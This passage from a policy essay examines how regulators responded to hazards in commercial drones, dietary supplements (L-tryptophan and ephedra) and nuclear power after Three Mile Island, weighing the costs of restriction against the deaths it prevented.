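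Injuries are better recorded. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* finds that most drone injuries to American children are to the head and face, and cites cases of a fractured skull and ruptured eyes. DroneXL (2025) reports that a police drone in Kent, England, hit a power line in October 2025, fell and badly injured a child's hand.

### The near-disasters

A drone that hits a crewed aircraft could kill many more people than one that falls to the ground, and there have been several close calls. In September 2017 a hobbyist's drone hit an Army Black Hawk helicopter near New York at about 300 feet. The helicopter landed safely with a dented rotor blade and pieces of drone in its oil cooler fan. According to AVweb's *NTSB Blames Drone Operator In Collision*, the drone's owner did not know about a temporary flight restriction in the area. The NTSB noted in its report that hobbyists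 needed no training or certificate.

That December Congress used a defence bill to restore a 2015 FAA rule requiring hobbyists to register their drones. A court had struck the rule down in May because a 2012 law protected model aircraft. The rule was older than the collision, so restoring it may not have been a response, despite the timing. In February 2018 a student pilot and an instructor crash-landed a helicopter in South Carolina. Neither was hurt, and they told police that a small drone had appeared in front of them. Fortune (2018) said this might be the first American aircraft crash caused by a drone.

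The most expensive incident may not have involved a drone. From 19 to 21 December 2018, reported drone sightings repeatedly closed the runway at London's Gatwick Airport, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police held an innocent couple, who later won compensation, and never found a culprit. In March 2019 the British government widened the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to roughly five. The law requiring owners to register and pass a test took effect that November, but it had been enacted before the sightings. The wider zone placed little burden on legitimate operators, who could still ask an airport for permission. It seems reasonable even if nobody flew a drone over Gatwick, although it would not stop someone determined to disrupt an airport.

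In January 2025 a drone put a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. The plane landed safely but had to leave service for repairs while the fires were still burning. The drone's owner had launched it to look at fire damage, flown it more than two kilometres and lost sight of it. Flying there was already illegal, and the owner pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Officials still went on loosening the rules for other drone operators. In June the White House issued one order to speed up commercial drone flights and another on enforcement against illegal ones, and in August the FAA proposed Part 108.

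### What the restriction cost

The most frequently cited estimate comes from the drone trade association AUVSI, which predicted in 2016 that Part 107 would generate more than $82 billion for the American economy and 100,000 jobs over ten years (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Issues Final Commercial Drone Regulations*, 2016). Spread evenly, that is about $8 billion for each year of delay. The association had an incentive to choose a large number, and money that customers would otherwise have spent on helicopters, ladders and surveyors is not a gain to the economy. GAO's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) classes Part 107 as a major rule, which usually means an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. Nobody seems to have made an independent estimate that would narrow the range between these figures.

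The harm from the ban also depends on when drones became worth using. AIN reports that cheap quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones most photographers fly, arrived only a few years before Part 107. If so, the ban did little harm in 2007, when few businesses could have bought a suitable drone, but considerable harm from about 2012, which makes the relevant delay closer to four years than nine.

American rules can't be the only reason that few parcels arrive by air, because drone delivery hasn't become common in Australia either. Australia wrote rules for commercial drones in 2002, before any other country, and firms could get an operator's certificate there while American firms were shut out. Very few did so in the first decade. In 2016 Australia dropped the certificate for businesses flying drones under two kilograms. A drone filming a triathlon had injured an athlete in 2014, but no drone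 death in Australia has drawn wide notice. Australia's early rules did attract some work. Google tested delivery drones in Queensland in 2014, while Amazon told the US Senate in 2015 that the FAA had taken so long to approve one of its test drones that the model was already obsolete. But Google's sister company Wing closed its Canberra delivery service in 2023, after residents had complained about the noise.

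The American delay seems to have hurt farming most. Japanese growers were spraying rice from remote-controlled helicopters by the 1990s. Yamaha, which made them, could not do the same work commercially in the United States until the FAA granted an exemption in 2015. IFPRI, a food policy research institute, estimates that Japan has about 20,000 agricultural drones and China 250,000. The United States had 1,000 registered in January 2024 and almost 5,500 by July 2025. In China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand, drones already service an area equal to at least 30 per cent of cropland. Some of the gap is unrelated to the FAA, since large American fields suit tractors and crop-dusting planes, and American officials distrust Chinese-made drones, which dominate the market. But the recent fivefold rise in American registrations suggests that there was unmet demand.

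Restrictions meant to save lives can also lead to deaths. The summary of the National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) opens with a rescue in January 2018, when an Australian lifeguard practising with a shark-spotting drone used it to drop a float to two swimmers in rough surf. Congress had asked for the study and the FAA paid for it. Werfelman (2018), in *'Overly Conservative'*, reported the committee's conclusion that the agency was often "overly conservative" because officials feared making a mistake. Dooley (2018), in *Federal Aviation Administration drone rules 'overly strict,' new report says*, reported its finding that the FAA overestimated both the likelihood and the severity of accidents and kept a "near-zero tolerance for risk". The agency had judged drones against a standard of no accidents, though it could have compared their risks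 with those of the helicopter crews and tower climbers they might replace.

The FAA's delay also left room for states to write their own rules, often because of worries about privacy. The National Academies' *Evolving Law on Airport Implications by Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) counts at least 38 states that considered drone bills in 2016, and 18 that passed them. The FAA declined to include a general override of state law in Part 107, so operators who had waited years for one set of rules faced different rules in different states. Meanwhile, firms that obeyed the ban lost work to firms that ignored it, as Ravich (2018) complains in *Grounding Innovation*. Ravich calls the early restrictions a de facto ban that rested on "ephemeral fears rather than data". A law professor and former general counsel of a drone company that won one of the first exemptions, Ravich would prefer to allow commercial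 drones by default and punish reckless operators afterwards.

The FAA defends its pace in *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), describing a "crawl-walk-run" approach in which small early operations supplied the data for later rules. That fairly describes the years since 2014, but not the years before, when the FAA had issued fewer than 120 experimental certificates and was collecting little data on commercial flying. Jones Day proposed at the time that the FAA let businesses fly small drones under voluntary standards and that it gather reports from them, which would have given it the data sooner.

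### Did the rules prevent a backlash?

The rules themselves may explain the calm. The FAA kept drones low, under 55 pounds, and away from airports and crowds, which may have prevented an accident that would have turned the public against them. Crash tests make this plausible. For *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), Campolettano, Bland and colleagues flew three drones weighing 1.2 to 11 kilograms into a crash-test dummy and also dropped them on it. The estimated risk of serious injury reached 11.6 per cent in the flight tests and exceeded 50 per cent in several of the drops. Risk rose with weight, and they judged the larger models unsafe to fly over people. Part 107 allows drones of up to about 25 kilograms, more than twice the weight of the heaviest one they tested, so the original ban on flying over bystanders was probably worth having.

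The other explanation is that small drones were never dangerous enough to cause a backlash. Hobbyists flew similar machines without licences and, until 2015, without registration. By 2016 hundreds of thousands of Americans had registered drones, and no bystander's death in the United States seems to have been widely attributed to one. Many businesses had been flying illegally too. If those untrained people killed no bystander, a few thousand photographers and surveyors with permission would probably not have killed one either.

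The two explanations apply to different parts of the rules. Limits on height, weight, crowds and airports reduce the harm that a drone can do, and the crash tests support them. The requirement that each business ask for permission kept careful people from flying at all and created most of the burden. The FAA dropped that requirement for ordinary flights in 2016 but kept the limits. The number of legal commercial pilots rose more than tenfold within a year, and no run of deaths followed. On that evidence, the case-by-case system did more harm than good, at least from about 2012, when useful drones were available. California's permits for driverless cars, by contrast, let companies carry paying passengers as they gained experience.

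This evidence is weak for one event, a drone bringing down an airliner. Such a collision might happen once in several decades, so ten years without one since Part 107 is little evidence that the risk is low. It would also kill more people than any accident described here. The limits near airports are meant to prevent it, but the pilots most likely to cause it are the ones who don't read the rules. The owners of the drones that hit the Black Hawk and the firefighting plane were both flying for fun in airspace that was already closed to them.

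## Dietary supplements from L-tryptophan to the ephedra ban

The FAA restricted commercial drones before one had killed anybody, but Congress loosened the rules on dietary supplements after a fatal contamination. Contaminated L-tryptophan killed at least 38 people from 1989 onwards, and in 1994 Congress made it harder for the FDA to act against supplements. The agency then took until 2004 to ban ephedra, a herbal stimulant that it had been concerned about since 1993. Throughout that time the industry ran a voluntary safety programme for ephedra, so the episode is also a more direct test of self-regulation than gene therapy or self-driving cars were.

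### The tryptophan illness of 1989

L-tryptophan is an amino acid found in foods such as chicken, milk and eggs. In 1989 Americans could also buy it in capsules without a prescription. That autumn, doctors in New Mexico identified a cluster of tryptophan users with severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The new illness, eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, damaged some patients' nerves badly enough to paralyse them.

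According to CDC's *Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome and L-Tryptophan-Containing Products* (1989), state health departments had reported 360 cases by 21 November. Three states had finished studies of the link with tryptophan, though New Mexico's included only 12 patients. A recall that month removed over-the-counter tryptophan from stores. CDC's *Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome Associated with Ingestion of L-Tryptophan* (1990) reported 1,046 cases and seven deaths by 9 January. By July, *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990) put the totals at 1,531 cases and 27 deaths. The number of cases hardly rose after that, but in 1993 the FDA put the number of deaths at 38. The true numbers were probably higher because, as the CDC update *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* notes, the agency relied on doctors and patients to come forward.

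In the July count, 97 per cent of patients had taken tryptophan before they fell ill. That figure may exaggerate the link, since doctors who had read the news would look for the illness in people who took the capsules. The sharp fall in new cases after the recall is better evidence.

Researchers traced the illness to impurities in batches from one Japanese manufacturer, according to *The Microbiome and Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease*, a review that covers tryptophan in passing. *Simultaneous determination of l-tryptophan impurities in meat products* attributes the contamination to changes in the manufacturing process. Nobody could have known in November 1989 that the problem came from one manufacturer, so recalling every brand was reasonable. The restrictions that followed are harder to defend, because they lasted more than ten years and only one firm had contaminated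 the ingredient. The FDA eased its limits on sales in February 2001 and kept some limits on imports until 2005, according to *Eosinophilia–myalgia Syndrome* on FindZebra, an online medical reference. But the suspect batches contained more than 60 minor contaminants, so it must have been hard to specify what a safe batch had to be free of.

L-tryptophan supplements returned to the market. *Detection of impurities in dietary supplements containing l-tryptophan* searched a federal database of supplement labels and found more than 800 products containing it.

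### How Congress answered the FDA

The FDA had been trying to control supplements for decades before anyone fell ill. Sachs (2005), in *Ephedra and the Failure of Dietary Supplement Regulation*, describes repeated defeats. In 1962 the agency proposed limits on the strength of vitamin pills, and the public objected in large numbers. A court sent back a later version that would have treated high-dose vitamins as drugs, and in 1976 Congress barred the FDA from setting maximum strengths. The agency then tried to classify supplement ingredients as food additives, which need approval before sale, but in 1993 a federal appeals court rejected this as an "Alice-in-Wonderland approach."

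In June 1993 the FDA published a notice on how it might regulate supplements. It cited the tryptophan deaths and recent reports of serious illness from herbal products as reasons for concern, and said it could treat some supplements as drugs, depending on their intended use. By then the agency was already in a dispute with Congress about the health claims that supplement makers could print on their labels. Consumers sent legislators huge numbers of letters, telephone calls and telegrams in 1992 and 1993, according to RAPS's *Dietary Supplements and Public Safety* (2019), a defence of the resulting law published by a society for regulatory professionals.

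The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA), which both houses of Congress passed unanimously, declared the FDA's notice void. It widened the definition of a supplement to include herbs and amino acids, and it classed supplements as food, so sellers didn't need approval first. To remove a supplement, the FDA had to prove that it presented a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when used as labeled. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could also act against an imminent hazard. Firms had to notify the FDA 75 days before selling certain new ingredients, and the agency could write manufacturing rules. DSHEA did not require companies to tell the FDA when a product hurt someone.

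The tryptophan deaths gave the FDA its best argument for more control, yet the agency ended up with less. This doesn't fit the regulatory ratchet, the idea that accidents only ever tighten rules. But DSHEA was hardly a considered response to the deaths. It settled a dispute about vitamins that was more than 30 years old, and the contamination was easy to see as one manufacturer's mistake.

### The ephedra reports

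Ephedra, or ma huang, is a plant that Chinese doctors have long used for asthma and colds. Its main active ingredient, ephedrine, raises the heart rate and blood pressure. The FDA regulated synthetic ephedrine as a drug, and in 1983 it banned drugs that combined ephedrine with caffeine. After DSHEA, companies could sell the same combination as a supplement if the ephedrine came from the plant. They marketed it for weight loss, muscle building and energy, and sometimes as a legal substitute for street drugs.

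The FDA began receiving adverse event reports about ephedra supplements in 1993. Some users reported anxiety or insomnia, while others had heart attacks and strokes, including young adults who should have been at little risk. A panel of experts met in October 1995 without reaching a conclusion. When it met again in August 1996, some members doubted that any dose was safe. By June 1997 the agency had more than 800 reports, and it proposed a rule that would have limited ephedrine and its chemical relatives to 8 milligrams a dose and 24 milligrams a day, for at most seven days. The rule would also have banned combinations with caffeine and other stimulants, and required a warning that taking too much could cause a heart attack, a stroke or death.

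The FDA admitted that it couldn't call 8 milligrams safe, because the evidence to establish a safe level did not exist. Manufacturers and many customers attacked the limits as arbitrary, and the House Committee on Science asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to examine them. In 1999 the GAO agreed that the number of reports justified concern but found that the reports could not support the dose and duration limits. In its sample, 45 per cent of the reports left out the dose, the frequency or the length of use, and 24 per cent left out all three. In April 2000 the FDA withdrew those limits. It kept the proposed ban on combining stimulants and a proposed warning, but put neither into force.

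That November the researchers Christine Haller and Neal Benowitz published a review of 140 more recent reports, which they had done at the FDA's request. They judged that ephedra had definitely or probably caused 31 per cent of the events and possibly caused another 31 per cent. Ten people had died and 13 had permanent disabilities.

The FDA had no obvious way to get better evidence. If a supplement causes a stroke in one user in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 people would almost certainly record no strokes, and a trial large enough to detect the risk would take years. It would also be ethically doubtful to give people a substance suspected of causing strokes in return for a little weight loss. DSHEA did not require sellers to run such trials, and the FDA couldn't make them hand over their own records. Those two gaps seem to explain the delay more than timidity at the agency does.

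### The industry's own limits

Five trade associations had adopted a voluntary programme for ephedra in 1994, three years before the FDA's proposal. According to *Dietary Supplements*, a briefing for Congress (Porter, 2004), members would limit a serving to 25 milligrams and a day's use to 100, and state the amount on the label. They would not add synthetic ephedrine or advertise the product as a way to get high. Labels would warn against use by anyone under 18, pregnant women and people with heart disease or high blood pressure, among others, and tell users to stop and call a doctor if they had symptoms such as a rapid heartbeat.

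The trade groups had based their limits on the FDA's own terms for asthma drugs, so their limits were far looser than the ones the agency wanted for supplements.

| Rule | Per dose | Per day | Combined with caffeine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade bodies' programme (1994) | 25 mg | 100 mg | Not restricted |
| FDA's proposal for supplements (1997) | 8 mg | 24 mg | Banned |
| Canada's rule (2002) | 8 mg | 32 mg | Banned |
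| FDA's terms for asthma drugs | 25 mg | 150 mg | Banned |

The industry had a fair point that 24 milligrams seemed an odd place to draw the line when people with asthma could buy 150 milligrams a day over the counter. But people with asthma take ephedrine to breathe, preferably under a doctor's care and without caffeine in the same pill. Dieters get a much smaller benefit for the risk. The caffeine also matters, because a later review by RAND, a research institute, found that combining it with ephedrine increased heart palpitations and psychiatric symptoms.

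The 100-milligram daily limit was slightly above the amount that the industry's own reviewers had called safe. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, one of the five associations, paid for their review and announced the results in December 2000. The reviewers found no adverse effects at up to 90 milligrams a day in doses of up to 30 milligrams.

It isn't clear how many companies followed the programme. In October 2000 four of the associations told the FDA that virtually all the major manufacturers and distributors had adopted it. Porter says that not every manufacturer did, and nobody seems to have audited the industry independently. A limit of 25 milligrams also can't protect people much if sellers don't know what is in their pills. In half of the 20 ephedra supplements the FDA tested, the amount differed from the label, sometimes by more than 20 per cent, and one supplement contained no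 ephedra.

The warnings also had limits. Sean Riggins, a 16-year-old football player in Illinois, bought ephedra pills at a convenience store in 2002 and took them with a caffeinated drink, apparently a pre-game habit among local students. He died of a heart attack the next day. Investigators learned of the habit too late to test his body for ephedra, so ephedra's role in his death remains uncertain. The president of the company that made the pills later told Congress that it had never employed a doctor, pharmacologist or chemist to formulate its ephedra products.

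The programme probably helped a little to delay the ban, because it gave the associations a standard to offer in place of the FDA's rule. They asked the agency to adopt that standard in 1999 and 2000, and Ohio, Washington, Hawaii and Michigan wrote it into their own rules. But the GAO's criticism, the burden of proof and the industry's political support did more damage to the 1997 proposal. Senators Orrin Hatch and Tom Harkin led the lobbying against the rule. Between 1994 and 2000, Hatch received more than $80,000 from supplement makers and Harkin more than $72,000.

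The programme didn't soften the eventual reaction. The FDA's 1997 proposal would have left low-dose ephedra on sale with a warning, and in 2004 the agency banned it entirely. Even so, the companies might not have done better by accepting the 1997 proposal, since few people would buy a diet pill that they had to stop taking after a week.

### What Metabolife had in its files

The largest gap in the FDA's evidence was in the telephone records of Metabolife, which sold one of the best-known ephedra diet pills, Metabolife 356. In 1999 the company told the FDA that no customer had ever notified it of a serious health problem caused by the pill. Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois told a hearing that, after the Justice Department opened an investigation and customers sued, it emerged that the company had received 16,500 reports of harm (House Committee on Government Reform, *10 Years After the Implementation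 of DSHEA*, 2004). About 2,000 concerned significant heart, neurological or psychiatric problems.

Durbin had campaigned against ephedra and chose the most striking totals. The GAO searched Metabolife's records of calls from 1997 to 2002 only for heart attacks, strokes, seizures, cardiac arrests and deaths, and found 96. Other reviewers' counts ranged from 65 to 107. Even Metabolife's own count, 78, contradicted what the company had told the FDA.

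RAND's reviewers examined more than 18,000 Metabolife files and found nearly all of them too poorly documented to judge whether ephedra had caused any harm. One handwritten note mentioned a migraine, a refund and the death of a sister's husband, and the reviewers couldn't tell who had taken the pills. If the company had asked each caller about dose, timing and medical history, regulators on both sides of the argument would have had usable evidence. The FDA didn't receive the full files until July 2003, after Metabolife had first supplied redacted copies.

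Under DSHEA, the company had no duty to report these calls and could legally keep them to itself as long as it didn't lie about them. Cruise, by contrast, got into criminal trouble two decades later because a federal order required it to describe its crash.

### From Steve Bechler's death to the ban

Ephedra had no clear first fatal incident. Deaths had been reported since the early 1990s, including that of Peter Schlendorf, a 20-year-old college student who died on a spring-break trip to Florida after taking a supplement marketed as a natural high. Florida restricted ephedra products in response, but the federal government did not.

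The death of Steve Bechler, a Baltimore Orioles pitcher, prompted the federal government to act. He arrived at spring training in February 2003 about ten pounds over his expected weight and was taking Xenadrine, an ephedra supplement, to lose it. He collapsed and died that month. The autopsy report listed ephedra as a contributing cause. Xenadrine's maker, Cytodyne, blamed heat stroke and pointed to obesity, high blood pressure, heart disease, the weather and poor medical supervision. A congressman replied that most of the extra weight recorded at the autopsy was fluid from the attempts to save Bechler. Both sides may have been partly right, since a stimulant is likely to be most dangerous to someone who is already overheated and unwell.

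By the end of February the FDA had reopened its 1997 proposal. Its official reason was the RAND review, which found that ephedra produced modest short-term weight loss but found no good evidence that it improved athletic performance. A separate analysis of poison reports from 2001 found that ephedra products accounted for 64 per cent of adverse reactions to herbal products but less than 1 per cent of herbal sales. This was better evidence than the agency had had in 1997. Still, RAND, like the GAO, wanted more studies before blaming ephedra for heart attacks and deaths, and the FDA probably would not have moved as it did without the publicity over Bechler.

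In May 2003, after Riggins's death, Illinois became the first state to ban sales of ephedra supplements. New York and California followed. On 30 December 2003 federal officials announced a national ban, which took effect on 12 April 2004. It exempted traditional Chinese medicines, teas and over-the-counter drugs. The FDA had never before used DSHEA to remove an ingredient from the market.

By that time much of the business had gone. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Fans of Herb Had Moved On to Newer Supplements* reported that sales were already plunging. Twinlab and Herbalife had stopped selling ephedra in 2002, and the retail chain GNC in 2003, generally citing its poor image and the threat of lawsuits. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen said that losses in court had made the sellers uninsurable. Many sellers switched to bitter orange, which contains a similar stimulant called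 synephrine. Lawsuits and insurers had thus helped remove some ephedra products from the market before the FDA banned them.

No court had ruled on what "significant or unreasonable risk" meant, and the FDA's commissioner, Mark McClellan, had given this as one reason the agency was slow to act. The FDA decided that "unreasonable" meant weighing a product's risks against its benefits, so even a modest risk could be unreasonable if the benefit was small. The industry won a ruling against the ban in 2005, but a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2006.

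### Was the ban an overreaction?

The best evidence of the ban's effect comes from a study of poison-centre records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015 and reported by Emery in *FDA ban nearly wiped out deaths, poisonings from ephedra*. Reported ephedra poisonings peaked at 10,326 in 2002 and fell to 180 in 2013. Cases with major effects, which usually meant critical care in hospital, fell from 108 in 2002 to three or fewer by 2008.

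| Year | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ephedra ban doesn't account for the whole decline in poisonings, which began earlier, as large sellers left the market and three states acted. One researcher on the study suggested that the early decline might have been ordinary fluctuation, but that explanation seems inadequate given that sales were collapsing. Deaths, however, were highest in 2003 and 2004, after several of the best-known companies had quit. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that voluntary exits couldn't reach the remaining sellers and their customers.

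If ephedra deaths had continued at the average rate of 2001 to 2004, poison centres would have recorded about 47 from 2005 to 2013, compared with the two they did record. Some of that difference would have come without the ban, because sales were falling. But not every death is reported to poison centres, so the ban could still have saved that many people.

Industry groups estimated that 12 million people used ephedra. If that is right, the poison centres recorded less than one death a year for every two million users, which is a lower risk than many people accept without thinking about it. The ban also took the product away from the great majority who came to no harm, some of whom told the FDA that it had changed their lives. These are reasonable objections, but the only demonstrated benefit was a few pounds of short-term weight loss, nobody could identify in advance which users would have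 a stroke, and similar stimulants remained on sale.

Substitutes are the more serious problem for the ban's supporters, because the study counted ephedra poisonings and would have missed harm from bitter orange or other replacements. McClellan had warned that bitter orange might pose similar risks, and there was little research on it. But substitutes would have had to cause a lot of harm to offset a fall from 10,000 poisonings to 180, and harm on that scale would probably have been noticed.

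On this evidence, the ban was not an overreaction, and if officials erred, it was by acting too slowly. Canada banned high-dose ephedra and caffeine combinations in January 2002, on almost the same terms that the FDA had proposed in 1997 and withdrawn in 2000. American poison centres recorded 16 deaths between 2002 and 2004.

### The law survived

Many people expected the ban to lead to broader regulation of supplements. Representative John Dingell of Michigan wanted to "repeal the whole sorry mess", meaning DSHEA, according to New Hope Network's trade press report *Could ephedra ban save DSHEA?* (2004). The industry kept all three provisions that its strategists considered essential to defend: the definition of a supplement, the exemption from the rules on food additives, and the FDA's burden of proof.

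The industry's leaders defended DSHEA partly by giving up ephedra. New Hope Network's *Ephedra ban gets warm welcome by industry* (2004) reports that three trade groups issued a joint statement broadly supporting the ban. Two of them had petitioned the FDA less than four years earlier to adopt the 25-milligram limit. The groups now argued that the ban proved DSHEA worked, so Congress had no need to change it. This made commercial sense. In 2003 ephedra made up about a third of the $3.6 billion market for weight-loss supplements, or roughly $1.2 billion of the industry's $18.4 billion in sales. Losing that 6 or 7 per cent was much better than having to get every product approved.

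The ephedra ban is weak evidence that the law worked, because an agency can't often repeat the effort it took. The FDA needed seven years from its first proposal to remove one ingredient with an unusually bad record, and the process involved a large review by an outside institute and tens of thousands of public comments.

In 2004, Durbin asked Congress to require safety reviews of stimulants before sale and to make companies report serious harm. Congress never required the reviews, but the reporting requirement became law in 2006 and directly addressed what Metabolife had done. Manufacturers must now tell the FDA about a serious adverse event within about two weeks of learning of it and keep records of every complaint for six years.

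The manufacturing rules took even longer. DSHEA authorized the FDA to write them in 1994, but the agency didn't propose them until March 2003, after inspectors had found pests and leaking pipes in factories. It issued them in 2007 and brought them fully into force in 2010. These rules were the most relevant to the tryptophan disaster, a manufacturing failure, but they took full effect 21 years after it. RAPS concedes that many smaller firms still don't follow them. In 2011 Congress also gave the FDA power to order recalls of food, including supplements.

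None of this seems to have held the industry back.

| Year | Estimated US supplement sales |
|---|---|
| 1994 | $4 billion |
| 2003 | $18.4 billion |
| 2019 | More than $46 billion |
| 2025 | $74.15 billion |

The last figure comes from New Hope Network's *Nutrition Business Journal Releases 2026 Supplement Business Report* (2026), which forecasts almost $100 billion by 2029. Ingredients Network (2026) gives the same total for 2025, with growth of 7.1 per cent that year. The early figures are rough. Telephone surveys that the FDA used for its 2003 manufacturing proposal put annual spending at about $8.5 billion, less than half the press estimate for the same year, presumably because the two counted different products. None of the totals are adjusted for inflation, and DSHEA's wider definition immediately reclassified some existing products as supplements.

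Taken at face value, the sales figures imply growth of about 18 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003 and about 6 per cent a year from 2003 to 2019. Growth probably slowed because a small, newly deregulated industry had matured, rather than because of the ephedra scandal and the new rules, since a lasting loss of confidence should have made sales fall. Sales never seem to have dropped, so by the usual test the industry needed no recovery, although ephedra supplements themselves have not returned.

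### Later products and the rules in 2026

Companies have kept selling dangerous products as supplements, including some that contain the stimulant DMAA, steroids, or the active ingredients of prescription drugs for depression and impotence. In such cases the FDA argues that the substance doesn't meet the legal definition of a dietary ingredient, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone came to harm. That argument doesn't work against a harmful herb, because herbs meet that definition. The FDA has also used its recall power against a weight-loss product called OxyElite Pro. Officials can act faster than they did with ephedra, but mostly after customers have taken the product.

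Doctors and manufacturers still disagree about whether current regulation of supplements is good enough. The American College of Physicians' *ACP says underregulated dietary supplements endanger public health* (2026) reports that more than half of American adults take supplements, but only a quarter take ones that a health professional recommended. According to Nutritional Outlook (2026), the physicians' ten-point plan includes FDA approval before sale, which Congress rejected in 1994. The Natural Products Association (2026), a trade group, replied that this would raise prices and stop new ingredients from being introduced.

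The proposal with the best prospects is much smaller, a mandatory list of every supplement on the market. The FDA asked for one in 2019 because it had no such list. The Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026 would make companies submit their labels and ingredients for a public database. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, which ran the ephedra programme with the other trade bodies, emphasises that the bill keeps DSHEA and adds no requirement for approval before sale. Other parts of the industry have objected to a list since 2019.

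Some changes under discussion would loosen the rules. In September 2026 Representative Diana Harshbarger introduced a bill to narrow the FDA's power to exclude an ingredient because a drug company had studied it first (Daniells, 2026, *New bill seeks to fix drug preclusion provision*). In October the FDA published final guidance on how firms should show that a new ingredient is safe. *NDI notifications* (Daniells, 2026) describes it as more flexible than before, with 25 years of documented safe use as a suggested benchmark. The guidance came 32 years after the law it interprets, and some of its sections are still unfinished.

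No death prompted any of this. Sherman (2026), in *Mid-year 2026*, found that no single event had changed the rules in the first half of the year, and that companies were responding to accumulated FDA initiatives, state laws, bills and lawsuits. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, expects disputes over the product list when the new Congress meets in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

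## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island: an industry that did not recover

Gene therapy, self-driving cars, commercial drones and dietary supplements all survived, but nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that did not recover. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American utilities ordered no new reactors for more than 25 years. However, they had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975. This doesn't fit well with the familiar account in *The Invisible Graveyard*, a Risk & Progress essay against excessive precaution, which says that although nobody died, risk-averse institutions then regulated the industry "to near-death".

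### The accident

Nuclear power was already under strict federal control before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required a utility to get one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and a standing committee of outside experts advised the agency on safety.

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. on 28 March, and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but then failed to close, although the control-room instruments showed it as shut. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they relied on the level in a connected tank. Because that tank looked nearly full, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated.

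The roughly 2 million people around Three Mile Island received an average dose of about 1 millirem, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Natural radiation there gives people 100 to 125 millirem a year. The NRC assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small, and a common estimate is 5 cancer deaths per 10,000 people exposed to 1,000 millirem each. On that basis, the accident would eventually cause about one death among 2 million people, several hundred thousand of whom would die of cancer anyway. No study could detect one extra death among so many, so we can say only that the accident is not known to have killed anybody.

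An earlier American accident, at a small experimental Army reactor in Idaho, killed three people in January 1961. Few people outside the field noticed, and utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 29 in 1967. The Three Mile Island accident happened at a commercial plant near a state capital, and reporters covered it for days.

### The reaction

The NRC had other reactors of the same make shut down for modifications that spring. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was already shut down for refuelling when the accident happened, did not restart until 1985. The agency also paused licensing new plants. It issued no operating licences in 1979, then five for low-power testing and two for full power in 1980.

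President Carter appointed a 12-person commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission reported that the main problems were with people and organisations, including poorly trained operators and a regulator that concentrated on equipment. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, which never happened, and told the industry to set and enforce higher standards for itself. It did not call for a ban on new plants.

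The NRC then required better equipment and control rooms, more operator training, emergency drills with local authorities, and at least two resident inspectors for each plant. Most of these changes dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The refits related to the accident seem to have cost less than people often assume. According to the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2020), refits of all kinds added about 28 per cent to the capital cost of plants, but only 12 per cent of that spending related to Three Mile Island, or about 3 per cent of capital costs. Half of the refit spending came from other regulatory demands, such as the firewalls that the NRC required after a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Utilities chose to spend the remaining 38 per cent to improve operations.

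The 3 per cent leaves out the cost of delays and redesigns at unfinished plants, which could be much larger. The Shoreham plant on Long Island is an extreme example. After the accident the NRC required plans for evacuating the surrounding area, and the county government refused to take part in one. The plant received its full-power licence in April 1989, shut two months later and never restarted.

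### Orders fell before the accident

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists every American reactor order since 1953.

| Year | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors ordered | 38 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders cancelled | 7 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 18 |
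| Full-power licences | 6 | 15 | 15 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The decline in reactor orders began before the 1979 accident, so the accident can't have caused all of it. Orders fell by 90 per cent between 1973 and 1975, and in the four years before the accident utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37.

The Three Mile Island accident may have caused some of the later cancellations. At the end of 1978, utilities had 125 unfinished reactors on order or under construction. They eventually cancelled 71 and finished 51. The other three were still stalled in 2003, and one of them opened in 2016. Cancellations rose from 37 in the four years before 1979 to 48 in the next four. The 11 extra cancellations are a very rough estimate of the accident's effect. High interest rates and a recession must explain some of them, but without the accident the pace might have slowed, since utilities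 had already dropped many of their weakest projects.

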